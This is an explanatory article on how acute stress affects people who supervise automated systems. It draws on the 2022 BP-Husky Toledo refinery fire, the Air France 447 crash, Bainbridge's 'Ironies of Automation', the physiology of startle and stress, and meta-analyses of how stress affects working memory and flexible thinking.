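# How acute stress affects people who supervise automated systems

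## Supervising an automated system, and what is meant by stress

Automated systems do much of the routine work in refineries, power stations and aircraft, and in offices where software assesses loans and benefit claims. Most of these systems have a human supervisor who watches the system, judges whether it is working properly and steps in when it is not. A supervisor may have little to correct for weeks and then face a fault that leaves only minutes to respond. Acute stress is the short-lived bodily and mental response to a demand that a person judges threatening or beyond their control. How engineers should divide work between people and machines depends partly on whether people under acute stress can still work through an unfamiliar problem.

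### An evening in a refinery control room

On 20 September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers, brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed that evening's events in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024).

The night shift had taken over a crude-oil unit that had been unstable since the morning. Shortly before 5 pm the board operators, who run the unit from screens in the control room, changed the mix of crude oil going in. This upset the distillation tower, and the level rose quickly in a drum that collects naphtha, a flammable liquid. At 5:41 a board operator opened a valve to send the surplus to a neighbouring unit. The naphtha filled a tower there, overflowed through a bypass line and ran into the Fuel Gas Mix Drum, which supplies gas to furnaces and boilers.

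That drum's high-level alarm sounded at 6:10. It was one of 55 alarms at the console in about seven minutes, and there were 3,712 in twelve hours that day. At 6:16 or 6:17 a board operator radioed the outside crew and told them to drain the drum as fast as they could. The crew opened the normal drains, but naphtha kept arriving. At about 6:32 two of them also opened some smaller valves, one of which upset a level instrument, and its reading fell to zero while the drum was still full. A few minutes later the two were releasing naphtha onto the ground through a valve that only maintenance crews normally used. The vapour caught fire at 6:46. At 7:04 a board operator realised where the liquid was coming from and closed the valve that had been open since 5:41.

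Closing that valve takes one command at a console, but it took 54 minutes from the first high-level alarm to find out that it was the valve to close. In an abnormal event, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a response, act, and check that the action has worked. At Toledo, the board operators noticed the high level within minutes. To diagnose it, they had to connect the level in one vessel with the flow through another unit and with a decision made half an hour earlier for a different purpose. CSB notes that the most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes, for high flow from the neighbouring unit into the drum, might have given them a clue, but it came among hundreds of others. Without a diagnosis, they chose a poor response, and the crew tried to empty a vessel that was still filling. Anyone who then checked the level reading would have concluded that the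 draining was working.

### Supervisory control and three kinds of behaviour

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, described a computer that sits between the person and the process and does the continuous measuring and correcting. The person plans, gives the computer its commands, monitors how it carries them out, discovers when it fails or finishes, intervenes in emergencies and learns from experience. Sheridan's similar list in *Automation* has "diagnosing of problems" in place of discovering failure. The difference matters because an alarm can detect a failure that the supervisors must still diagnose, as happened at Toledo.

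How hard each of these jobs is depends on what the person already knows. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper that still shapes the field, refers to a classification by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who distinguished three kinds of behaviour:

- **Practised skill.** The action runs smoothly with little conscious attention, as when an experienced operator eases a valve to hold a level steady.
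- **Known rule.** The person recognises a situation and applies a stored response to it: this alarm means that the pump has tripped, so start the spare.
- **Reasoning from knowledge.** No rule fits. The person has to build an explanation from an understanding of how the plant works, and try out a plan mentally before risking it.

Analysis means working out what is happening or what to do by holding and comparing several pieces of information. It is part of reasoning from knowledge. Supervisors seldom need it to notice an alarm or turn a valve. They need it to diagnose an unfamiliar pattern, to choose between responses that carry different risks, and to check the result if the instruments disagree.

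These assignments are not fixed. Bainbridge points out that the same element of a task can call for different kinds of skill at different times, depending on practice and on how uncertain the situation is. At Toledo, for example, naphtha had overfilled the same drum by the same bypass route in 2019, but according to CSB the company did not effectively communicate that incident to its board operators. An operator who knew about it might have recognised the pattern in 2022, but the people at the console had to work it out.

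### Acute stress and the conditions that resemble it

Researchers have used the word "stress" in so many ways that some have proposed abandoning it. Yates, Klatzky and Young (1995), in *Cognitive Performance Under Stress*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume, defined it as a person's reaction to an apparent, significant threat to their welfare. A threat, in this account, is a gap the person perceives between a situation's demands and their own resources for meeting them. Stress therefore depends more on the person's judgement than on the actual danger. A surgical attendant who has not noticed that a heart monitor is malfunctioning feels no stress, however much danger the patient is in.

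Several other conditions often accompany acute stress, and people easily confuse them with it.

| Term | Meaning | An example on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Acute stress | A brief response to a demand that the person judges threatening or beyond their control | A rested supervisor at an idle console waits to hear whether yesterday's mistake will cost them their job |
| Arousal | How alert and activated the body and mind are | A supervisor has just run up the stairs |
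| Workload | How much of a person's mental capacity the task takes up | A planned start-up with dozens of readings to follow, all of them as expected, and no deadline |
| Time pressure | Less time for a decision than a careful decision needs | A student has six seconds to estimate a number, with nothing riding on the answer |
| Fatigue | Reduced capacity after long work or too little sleep | The last hour of an uneventful night shift |
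| Chronic stress | Stress that lasts for weeks, months or longer | A supervisor on a calm shift has worried since spring that the plant will close |

Stress overlaps with arousal, workload and fatigue. Acute stress nearly always raises arousal, though arousal also occurs without stress. Workload and fatigue can cause stress once a person doubts that they can cope, and *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004), a literature review for NASA, treats both as possible stressors.

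The example of time pressure comes from an experiment by Rothstein (1986), which Yates and colleagues describe. Rothstein taught students to predict a quantity from the heights of two bars, then gave half of them a six-second limit. The hurried students weighted the two bars more unequally. Some of them missed the deadline, so they had reason to doubt that they could keep up. But because they risked only a little pride, results like these are weak evidence about fear, though they are good evidence about hurry.

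Accounts of accidents have the same ambiguity. A Toledo board operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as alarms came in every few seconds. That could describe acute stress or the workload from the alarms, and the operator was also short of time. An investigation after the event cannot separate stress, workload and time pressure.

### How laboratories induce and measure stress

Experimenters can partly separate these conditions by randomly assigning people to a stressful or an easier procedure and then giving everyone the same task. The best-known procedure is the Trier Social Stress Test. The participant gets a few minutes to prepare a speech, often for an imaginary job interview, and delivers it to judges who keep their faces blank. The participant then does mental arithmetic aloud in front of the same judges, such as counting down from 1,022 in steps of 13 and starting again after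 every mistake. People in the comparison group usually talk and do easy sums without an audience. In the cold-water test, the participant holds a hand in ice water for up to about three minutes, and in some versions an experimenter watches and films. The comparison group uses warm water.

Researchers then need to confirm that the procedure worked. *Stress and Cognition* (Bourne and Yaroush, 2003), another review for NASA, divides the measures into bodily signs, self-reports and performance. The usual bodily signs are heart rate, which changes within seconds, and the hormone cortisol, which takes many minutes to peak in saliva. For a self-report, participants typically mark a point on a line between "not at all stressed" and "extremely stressed". Performance is the riskiest measure, because a researcher who infers stress from poor performance cannot then show that stress caused it.

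Measures of stress do not always agree. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues had 120 people do several tasks at once in a computer simulation. In the stressful scenario, one group worked under time pressure, a second under time pressure with a disturbing noise, and a third under time pressure with social evaluation modelled on the Trier test. Self-reported stress, self-reported workload and breathing rate all rose in the stressful scenario. Heart rate distinguished it from both easy scenarios only in the group that faced social evaluation. Researchers who relied on heart rate alone might therefore have concluded that time pressure with noise is not stressful. Because ratings of stress and workload rose together, the self-reports cannot show whether participants were feeling stress or workload.

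A larger difficulty is realism. Yates and colleagues argue that laboratory stressors are far milder than real ones, as ethics requires, and that informed consent removes most of the surprise. Experimenters have to hope that severe stress has the same kind of effect as mild stress, only stronger. The Trier test partly addresses this problem because it produces a marked hormonal response, which a simple deadline may not. But participants still know that the test will end in 15 minutes and that nobody will be hurt.

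Reviewers who pool many such experiments express the results as an effect size, often written *g*:

*g* = (average of the stressed group − average of the unstressed group) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

The standard deviation measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average, and reviewers add a slight correction when samples are small. Suppose that unstressed people solve 20 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A *g* of −0.2 then means that stressed people solve 19 on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average stressed person does better than about 42 per cent of the unstressed group, compared with 50 per cent for the average unstressed person. With a *g* of −0.5, the average stressed person would do better than about 31 per cent of the unstressed group, and with −0.8, about 21 per cent.

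A shift of −0.2 is hard to see in any one person. A randomly chosen stressed participant will still do better than a randomly chosen unstressed one about 44 per cent of the time. But the shift can matter where failures are rare and serious. If 5 per cent of unstressed people would score too low to handle a certain fault safely, lowering everyone's score by 0.2 raises that share to about 7.4 per cent. An average cannot show whether everyone's score falls by the same amount or most people hold steady while a few do much worse.

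### The argument in premises

Concern about stressed supervisors starts with Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation". Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody knew how to automate. People then take over mainly after something has gone wrong, when they need more skill and a lighter load than usual. Operators of manual plants used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in at once can act only on minimal information. The paper ends by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure.

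Bainbridge wrote much more about time pressure and lost practice than about threat. With a claim about acute stress added, the argument becomes more specific:

1. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people the abnormal cases.
2. Abnormal cases tend to cause acute stress.
3. Acute stress impairs analysis more than it impairs practised responses.
4. Abnormal cases need analysis.

Supervisors therefore perform worst when they are most needed. The accompanying design proposal is to do as much of the analysis as possible before anyone is under threat, and to build the results into displays, procedures and automatic actions.

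Safety bodies and regulators already write as though something like this were true. In its lessons from Toledo, CSB warns that badly designed alarms put extra stress on board operators, "reducing their effectiveness when it is needed most". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, extends Bainbridge's reasoning to people who review automated decisions, including those made by AI. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it cautions that these people may not be in a psychological or cognitive state to take control in high-stakes or unexpected situations. Its example, however, is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television show, which illustrates distraction rather than stress.

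The argument holds only if stress impairs analysis more than it impairs practised responses. If it impaired both equally, a drilled procedure would lose much of its advantage over reasoning on the spot. The argument also depends on whether the abnormal cases that automation leaves to people actually need analysis. It does not apply to a fault that a supervisor recognises at a glance, however frightening the fault is.

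The design proposal also assumes that somebody can foresee the case, which the premises do not establish. Bainbridge doubted that written procedures could cover every possibility, and found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

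## Startle and the fight-or-flight response, from the first second to the first hour

In the 1910s, the American physiologist Walter Cannon named the body's emergency reaction "fight or flight" in his work on fear, rage and pain. The term covers the fast part of acute stress, when adrenaline and noradrenaline prepare the body for immediate action. A startle reflex sometimes comes first, and cortisol rises some minutes later. A four-minute emergency ends before cortisol has risen much, but the one at Toledo lasted long enough for the whole sequence to occur.

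### The first minute

A loud bang, a flash or a lurch can set off the startle reflex within about a tenth of a second. The eyes blink, the shoulders rise, the elbows bend and the fingers curl. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first muscles react after about 14 milliseconds, whereas the prefrontal cortex needs about 500 milliseconds to process the event. The body therefore reacts before the person knows what has happened. The early signal goes to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to possible threats.

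If the slower assessment finds no threat, the reaction fades quickly. If the threat seems real, the fight-or-flight response develops over the next seconds. Heart rate and blood pressure rise, breathing speeds up, the pupils widen and more blood flows to the large muscles. The adrenal glands release adrenaline into the blood. The locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the brain stem, releases noradrenaline directly in the brain.

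Diarra and colleagues report that a startle disrupts simple movements for up to 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and that it impairs information processing for 30 to 60 seconds. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, estimate that this impairment lasts up to 30 seconds. Both estimates rely on the same few experiments, most of them done between 1959 and 1983 and several using sudden noises, so they are only a rough guide to how long a real emergency would disrupt someone.

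### Freezing

Some people freeze instead of fighting or fleeing. Martin and colleagues describe a captain who abandoned a take-off and closed the thrust levers, but then stared straight ahead without braking or selecting reverse thrust. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. They cite an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of people respond to life-threatening events with this kind of inaction.

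Laboratory researchers also use the word "freezing" for a briefer reaction, a few seconds in which the body goes still and the heart slows. In *Freezing of gaze during action preparation under threat imminence*, Rösler and Gamer (2019) showed 50 young adults signals that an unpleasant stimulus was coming, which they could sometimes avoid. When escape was possible, their hearts slowed and they looked around less. Those who showed these changes more strongly escaped faster. The review *Freeze for action* (2017) describes a shooting game in which the threat of an electric shock slowed players' hearts more when they were armed than when they could do nothing. Brief freezing may therefore be a way of preparing to act.

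People can freeze without being in physical danger. *Freezing in response to social threat* (2019) reports that people's hearts slowed when they looked at angry faces. But *How Temporal Predictability of Threat and Action Preparation Affect Defensive Freezing Responses* (2026) notes that the great majority of human studies give participants no action to prepare for, so these studies cannot show whether freezing helps people act. None of this work explains why the captain stayed still for so long. Even when freezing is useful, it may cause problems for a supervisor. Looking around less does no harm to someone who only has to press an escape key, but it may cause a supervisor with a dozen displays to miss the one that matters.

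### Cortisol and recovery

Cortisol takes longer because the signal passes through several glands before the adrenals release the hormone. Meier, Kollmann and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived control as a resilience factor*, took nine saliva samples from each participant before, during and after a stressful task. Cortisol rose clearly between the samples at about 6 and 17 minutes after the stress began. It usually peaks after 20 to 30 minutes. In the participants who showed a cortisol response, it was still falling at 73 minutes.

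The parts of the response also end at different times. In their review *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that the heart may be settling while cortisol is still rising. Some signs of inflammation in the blood appear later still. A person may also stay aroused after the demand has gone because they believe others are still judging them or because they don't yet know the consequences. Several studies link this brooding to slower cortisol recovery, although the effects are modest and most of the evidence is correlational. A supervisor who has just brought a plant under control often has reasons to brood, since a handover and an investigation lie ahead.

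Liu and colleagues found no validated threshold for judging when a person has recovered. A manager cannot use a heart-rate monitor or a fixed rest period to determine whether a supervisor is fit to continue after an emergency.

At Toledo, the vapour caught fire 36 minutes after the drum's first high-level alarm. If the crew's stress began with that alarm, their cortisol would have been near its peak when they released naphtha onto the ground. But nobody measured it, and the unit had been unstable since morning, so the stress may have begun much earlier.

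### How the stress response may weaken the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds information in mind, blocks distractions and lets people change strategy, all of which analysis requires. *Stress signalling pathways that impair prefrontal cortex structure and function* (Arnsten, 2009) describes a mechanism by which stress could quickly weaken this region. The mechanism depends on how much noradrenaline and dopamine reach the region, and on the receptors (molecules on a cell's surface) through which these chemicals act.

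1. In an alert, unstressed person, the brain stem releases moderate amounts of both chemicals. Noradrenaline binds most readily to alpha-2A receptors, which strengthen the firing of neurons that hold relevant information. Dopamine acts on D1 receptors, which quieten neurons that hold irrelevant information.
2. When a person faces a threat that seems beyond their control, the amygdala drives the brain stem to release much more of both.
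3. The extra noradrenaline now also acts on alpha-1 and beta-1 receptors, to which it binds less readily. The extra dopamine overstimulates the D1 receptors.
4. As Arnsten (2015), in *Stress weakens prefrontal networks*, explains, these receptors start chemical reactions inside the neuron that open potassium channels near its connections with other neurons. The connections weaken, and the neurons can no longer keep one another firing. The person loses hold of the information.
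5. High levels of the same chemicals strengthen the amygdala and the striatum, a region that supports habits. Control of behaviour moves towards quick emotional and habitual responses.

Most of the detail comes from rats and monkeys. In the main monkey task, a light flashes at one of eight positions, and the monkey waits a few seconds, then looks at the remembered position to earn juice. Electrodes record single prefrontal neurons that keep firing through the wait. Stress from loud noise made monkeys worse at a similar memory task, but not at a task that required no working memory. Drugs that block alpha-1 or D1 receptors prevented this kind of impairment, and a drug that stimulates alpha-1 receptors produced it without stress. These experiments are strong evidence of cause and effect in animals.

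Researchers cannot put drugs directly into a healthy volunteer's prefrontal cortex, so the human evidence is less direct. In one imaging study that Arnsten describes, people who watched an upsetting film did worse on a working-memory task and had less activity in the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex. The effect was larger in people with a gene variant that slows the breakdown of dopamine and noradrenaline. In another study, a drug that blocks beta receptors prevented stress from reducing cognitive flexibility. But *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance* (2020) found that raising noradrenaline did not affect working memory, and it describes the animal studies as the most compelling evidence for the link. Perhaps noradrenaline has to rise higher than it did in that experiment, or dopamine has to rise with it. The effect may also be smaller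 in people.

The mechanism applies to threats that seem uncontrollable. Arnsten notes that in early experiments, people who felt in control often showed no impairment, even when they had no real control. This is a problem for laboratory research, because every volunteer knows they are free to leave, which may make them feel in control.

### A shift between brain networks

Brain imaging gives a broader account of the same change. In *Stress-related noradrenergic activity prompts large-scale neural network reconfiguration*, Hermans, van Marle and colleagues (2011) exposed people to a fear-related stressor in a scanner. Activity in widely separated brain regions became more closely linked, most of all in people with the largest stress responses. These regions largely belong to the salience network, which picks out whatever seems urgent or threatening.

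Hermans and colleagues also found that a beta-blocker, which blocks some of noradrenaline's receptors, reduced the change in the network, but a drug that stops the body from making cortisol did not. Noradrenaline therefore seems to drive the early phase, which fits the finding that cortisol alone does not reproduce the working memory losses that follow stress.

Hermans and colleagues later extended this result into a two-phase model. According to the summary in *Disrupted upregulation of salience network connectivity during acute stress*, noradrenaline, adrenaline and dopamine put the brain on high alert in the first phase, with more activity in the salience network and stronger links within it. The review *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* (2025) adds that the executive-control network, which supports deliberate thought, is less active during this phase.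 After the stressor has passed, the balance between the two networks shifts back and deliberate thinking improves.

The evidence that acute stress increases activity in the salience network is better than the evidence that it reduces activity in the executive-control network. When Meier and colleagues scanned people doing mental arithmetic and rotating shapes in their heads under stress, regions of both networks were more active than during the same tasks without stress. The stressful version had tight time limits, so participants may have been working harder as well as feeling threatened. *Dynamic Shifts in Large-Scale Brain Network Balance As a Function of Arousal* offers a way to reconcile these results. It reports that the two networks work together most closely at moderate arousal, which suggests that mild stress may help people concentrate while severe stress makes it harder.

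Researchers know less about how brain networks return to normal after stress. Clemens, Wagels and colleagues (2017), in *Alerted default mode*, scanned people before and after a game meant to cause mild social stress, and found stronger links afterwards in the default-mode network, which is most active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander. *Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Based Analysis of Functional Connectivity in Chronic Stress* (2025) found that in chronically stressed people, links between attention, control and salience regions grew stronger both during stress and in recovery, though in different places. Liu and colleagues describe the human evidence on recovery as preliminary because the samples are modest and researchers have measured recovery over different intervals. The evidence is not yet enough to determine how long a supervisor should wait before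 making a difficult decision.

### Whether a supervisor at a desk has this response

Most supervisors of automated systems work in a control room or an office and face no physical danger, but the Trier Social Stress Test shows that people can have a marked hormonal response without it. Meier and colleagues applied the same principle to mental work that people do alone. While 116 young men solved problems in a scanner, a panel of supposed experts watched them over a live video link, signalled disapproval of slow or wrong answers and, halfway through, told them to do better. The software adjusted the time limits to each man's performance. Of the 98 who gave enough saliva to analyse, 63 per cent had a cortisol response. The others may still have had a rise in noradrenaline, which a saliva cortisol test does not measure.

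Studies of people at work have had similar results. *Cortisol levels and perceived stress in emergency call operators* (2025) describes earlier research in which operators' cortisol rose with the severity of the calls they took, and rose further as calls accumulated. The operators were safe themselves but were responsible for helping someone in danger. The board operators at Toledo were in a similar position, since they were directing colleagues standing next to the drum.

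Borghini, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, studied a job that closely resembles supervisory control. Sixteen newly trained air traffic controllers managed simulated traffic over Istanbul for an hour while sensors recorded their brain activity, heartbeat and sweating. The researchers interrupted them with 20-second events. In the mildest, a technician stood beside the controller and played with a loudly ringing phone. In the most stressful, an aircraft declared an emergency descent or the radar picture vanished. Both the controllers and the experts sitting behind them underestimated the stress indicated by the physiological measures. If that holds more widely, a control room cannot depend on stressed supervisors to report that they need help. But the sample was small, and the most stressful events always came in the third quarter of the hour,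 so some of the difference from the calm first quarter could reflect time on the task.

The form of the response also depends on how the person judges the demand. Psychologists call it a threat when the demand seems to exceed the person's skills and support, and a challenge when these seem at least sufficient. Heart rate rises in both states. In a challenge state, the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels relax. In a threat state, the vessels tighten, the heart pumps little more blood than before, and cortisol prolongs the response.

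*The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 studies with 7,418 participants, who did tasks ranging from mathematics and exams to darts and computer games. People in a challenge state, meaning that they felt equal to the task, performed slightly better. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the correlation between feeling equal to the task and performance was 0.18, which accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in performance. Only five of the studies directly manipulated people's state, and skill may explain some of the correlation, because skilled people are likely both to feel equal to a task and to do it well. The results give little support to the idea that persuading supervisors they are equal to a task would make them perform much better.

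The evidence on control is also mixed. On another day, Meier and colleagues gave the same men electric shocks and bursts of noise that they could not stop, although some came to believe that they could. The men who felt more in control also felt less helpless. But among the men who had a cortisol response to the judged task, those who felt more in control of the shocks and noise had produced more cortisol, not less as the researchers expected. A sense of control may make stress easier to bear without reducing the bodily response.

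A supervisor at a desk can therefore have an acute stress response, and many probably do when others are judging them or someone may be hurt. This response may differ from the response to physical danger. In *Sudden stress shifts human brain into survival mode* (2011), Hermans told Medical Xpress that pressure to achieve makes people try harder and causes stress, but not the acute fight-or-flight response the team wanted to study. An official behind on benefit claims probably feels something closer to that pressure than to fear. The prefrontal mechanism Arnsten describes is more likely to matter in a control room where an explosion is possible.

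### Startle, surprise and finding a new explanation

Startle is a reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event, while surprise is a reaction to an event that does not fit what a person expected and has to be explained. The surprising event can be an absence, such as an alarm that fails to sound. People often say a pilot was "startled" when they mean "surprised". Diarra and colleagues note that surprise appeared 902 times and startle 134 times in reports that US aviation staff filed between 1994 and 2013. Surprise is likely to be the more common problem for supervisors too, since software often fails without a sudden or intense signal.

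Martin and colleagues had eighteen pilots fly an approach in low cloud in an airline simulator, and presented a startling stimulus 40 feet above the height at which the pilots had to decide whether to land. Five flew normally, six reacted slightly late and seven performed very poorly, either abandoning the approach on impulse or reacting after a long delay. The counts alone do not show how many would have flown this difficult approach badly without the startle.

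Chen, Landman and colleagues (March 2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate startle from surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator. Two were normal. The others included a lightning strike, a failed engine, a main display that went black and a false stall warning. While flying, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. After each flight they rated how startled and how surprised they had been, each from 1 to 5.

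Responses to the numbers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on the startle scale, with a plausible range of about 15 to 83 milliseconds based on the standard error. Surprise had no significant link with speed once the analysis accounted for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios, and neither reaction had a significant link with accuracy. Responses were 257 milliseconds slower after an engine failure than in a normal take-off, which is more than the difference in response time between the bottom and the top of the startle scale. Older and more experienced pilots slowed down less.

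The study leaves open whether startle caused the slowing. The pilots gave their ratings after each flight, and a pilot who had struggled might have remembered the event as more startling. One of the six statements on the startle scale was about stress or frustration, so the score partly measures stress in general. The pilots also knew that they were safe. Sorting odd numbers from even ones takes little analysis, so the result shows that startled pilots had less attention to spare but doesn't show that they reasoned worse. The study also doesn't rule out an effect of surprise, since its events may have been too simple to demand much explaining, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

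Annemarie Landman, who co-wrote the study, had proposed with other colleagues in 2017 how startle and surprise might combine. In their model, a person interprets events through a "frame", an explanation that they use to make sense of what they see and predict what will happen next. A surprising event does not fit the frame. If the mismatch is small, the person adjusts the explanation. If it is large, they have to search for information and build a new one, which takes time and deliberate attention. Startle and stress make this search harder by drawing attention to whatever is loud or threatening. Until they find an explanation, the situation remains threatening and incomprehensible, and their stress rises further.

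If the model is right, practice at finding explanations should help more than practice at a known sequence of failures. Landman and other colleagues tested this in 2018 with 20 pilots in a simulator. Ten practised control problems in a predictable order, and ten practised the same problems in varied and unpredictable circumstances. The second group took longer to identify the failures during practice, but in a surprise test afterwards they understood the problem better and flew better. The test drew on knowledge both groups had just practised, so the result supports varied training for problems instructors can foresee, but is weak evidence of how pilots would handle a fault nobody has imagined or a surprise several years later.

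### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at high altitude and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau (BEA) reconstructed the flight from its recorders in a final report published in 2012.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were flying at 35,000 feet in the dark. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without reliable speeds, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand. The computers also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

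| Time (UTC) | The aircraft and its warnings | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects with an alarm, and the automatic thrust control follows. A displayed speed drops from about 275 to 60 knots. The stall warning sounds briefly. | The co-pilot on the right takes control, makes large corrections from side to side and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft is climbing. | The co-pilot on the left says that they have lost the speeds, reads out system messages in no clear order, and then tells his colleague several times to descend. The colleague lowers the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. |
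| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds continuously for 54 seconds. | The pilot flying applies full thrust and goes on pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentions the warning. |
| About 2:11:40 | The aircraft has passed its highest point, about 38,000 feet, and is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The measured speed becomes so low that the computers reject the data, and the stall warning stops. | The captain returns. None of the three identifies the stall. |
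| From about 2:12 | When the nose comes down a little, the data become valid and the stall warning returns. | The pilots say that they have no valid indications. Later both of them move their controls at the same time. |
| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. | |

The recorders captured the control movements, the alarms and the pilots' words. They did not store the speed on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying, so the record of what the pilots saw is incomplete. They also contain no measure of stress. The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in upsetting the flight path and in the pilots' failure to understand the situation, but this is an expert inference from the abruptness of the disconnection, the size of the control movements and the pilots' words.

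The timing fits part of this inference. The aircraft began to climb within seconds of the alarm, and the continuous stall warning started 46 seconds after the alarm. Both fall within the minute or so when a startle may impair thinking. Startle alone cannot explain what happened in the next three and a half minutes. Continuing fear might explain it, through the fast effects of noradrenaline, and so might a failed search for an explanation, as described in Landman's model. Cortisol could not have contributed much, because the recordings end less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

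Other explanations do not involve stress. The pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speeds. The stall warning stopped when the stall was deepest and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which made the correct action seem wrong. Even calm people could have misread those signals. The BEA found that other crews of similar Airbus aircraft had kept control after losing their speed readings and autopilot in cruise, so the sudden disconnection did not by itself make an accident inevitable.

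The accident only partly fits the argument about automation and analysis. It fits from the second minute, when the crew had to work out what was happening from contradictory evidence. But the first minute needed little analysis. A pilot who loses the speed readings in level cruise can hold the nose and the thrust roughly where they were, and Air France had a written procedure for unreliable airspeed, which neither pilot called for. The pilots first failed at recognizing a known problem and at the basic skill of keeping the aircraft level.

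## Working memory, flexible thinking and difficult decisions under acute stress

The crew of Air France 447 had to combine the aircraft's height, pitch and rate of descent with a warning that came and went to recognise the stall. This kind of reasoning needs abilities that psychologists call executive functions. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how acute stress affects these abilities, mostly with young adults who had just gone through the Trier test or the cold-water test.

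### Four abilities that stress may change

In *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016) pooled 51 of these experiments, with 2,486 participants. They looked at working memory, cognitive flexibility and two types of inhibition (ignoring distractions and stopping an action). A negative *g* in the table means stressed people did worse. The interval beside it is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

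| Ability | A typical test | A supervisor's use for it | Effect of stress (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory: holding and updating information | Say whether each letter matches the one shown two or three letters earlier | Comparing the levels in three vessels to work out which one is filling | −0.197 (−0.330 to −0.064) |
| Cognitive flexibility: dropping one rule or explanation for another | Sort cards by a rule that keeps changing | Giving up "the drum is not draining" for "the drum is still filling" | −0.300 (−0.577 to −0.023) |
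| Ignoring distractions | Respond to one item while others compete for attention | Following one trend while unrelated alarms sound | −0.208 (−0.379 to −0.035) |
| Stopping an action | Press a key at each signal, but hold back when a stop signal follows | Cancelling a command when a colleague shouts to wait | +0.296 (0.018 to 0.573) |

The three losses are small. Even on flexibility, where the loss was largest, the average stressed person did better than about 38 per cent of unstressed people. The flexibility figure is much less certain than the one for working memory, because it comes from six studies with 280 people rather than 34 studies with 1,353.

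The working memory average combines two different results. When a test pushed people near the limit of what they could hold, such as by having them compare each letter with the one three places back, *g* was −0.303. In easier tests it was −0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. A supervisor watching a single level would therefore lose very little working memory, but one comparing several vessels, flows and earlier decisions would lose more. A loss of 0.3 would raise a failure rate of 5 per cent among unstressed people to about 9 per cent.

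Tests for plant operators do not always reach this level of difficulty. *Operators' cognitive performance under extreme hot-humid exposure and its physiological-psychological mechanism* (2024) says that nuclear operators in an emergency must pick out crucial details from an enormous flow of information and hold them in working memory. It measured this by having participants compare each letter with the one shown two places earlier, which Shields and colleagues would not count as a high load. A threat could impair operators at the console without affecting their scores on such a test.

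Stress also impaired working memory and flexible thinking more in experiments with tighter controls, such as those that excluded smokers and people on medication and gave participants time to settle before the stressor. The statistical model of Shields and colleagues predicts a working memory effect of about −0.52 for a well-controlled experiment with a high memory load.

Shields and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as preparation for fighting or fleeing. Someone facing an attacker benefits from reacting to whatever stands out most and from controlling their movements precisely, and loses little by forgetting a list. The same changes would suit a supervisor who only has to hit an emergency stop, but not one who has to find out which of several valves is feeding a drum.

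### The dispute over unlike tests

Roos and colleagues (2017) objected that the meta-analysis pooled tests of different mental skills. In the Stroop test, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green and have to name the ink colour. Shields and colleagues counted this as stopping an action, since people must resist reading the word, but Roos and colleagues thought it might belong with ignoring distractions. They also pointed out that some experiments had not confirmed a rise in cortisol. And because stressors vary in length, they doubted that anyone could compare the experiments by the delay between stress and test.

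In *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas (2018) accepted that a pooled average cannot predict how stress will affect performance on any particular test, but argued that it can reveal an effect on the ability the tests share. Experiments that had confirmed a cortisol rise had similar results to the others, and controlling for when the stressor ended did not change the findings on delay.

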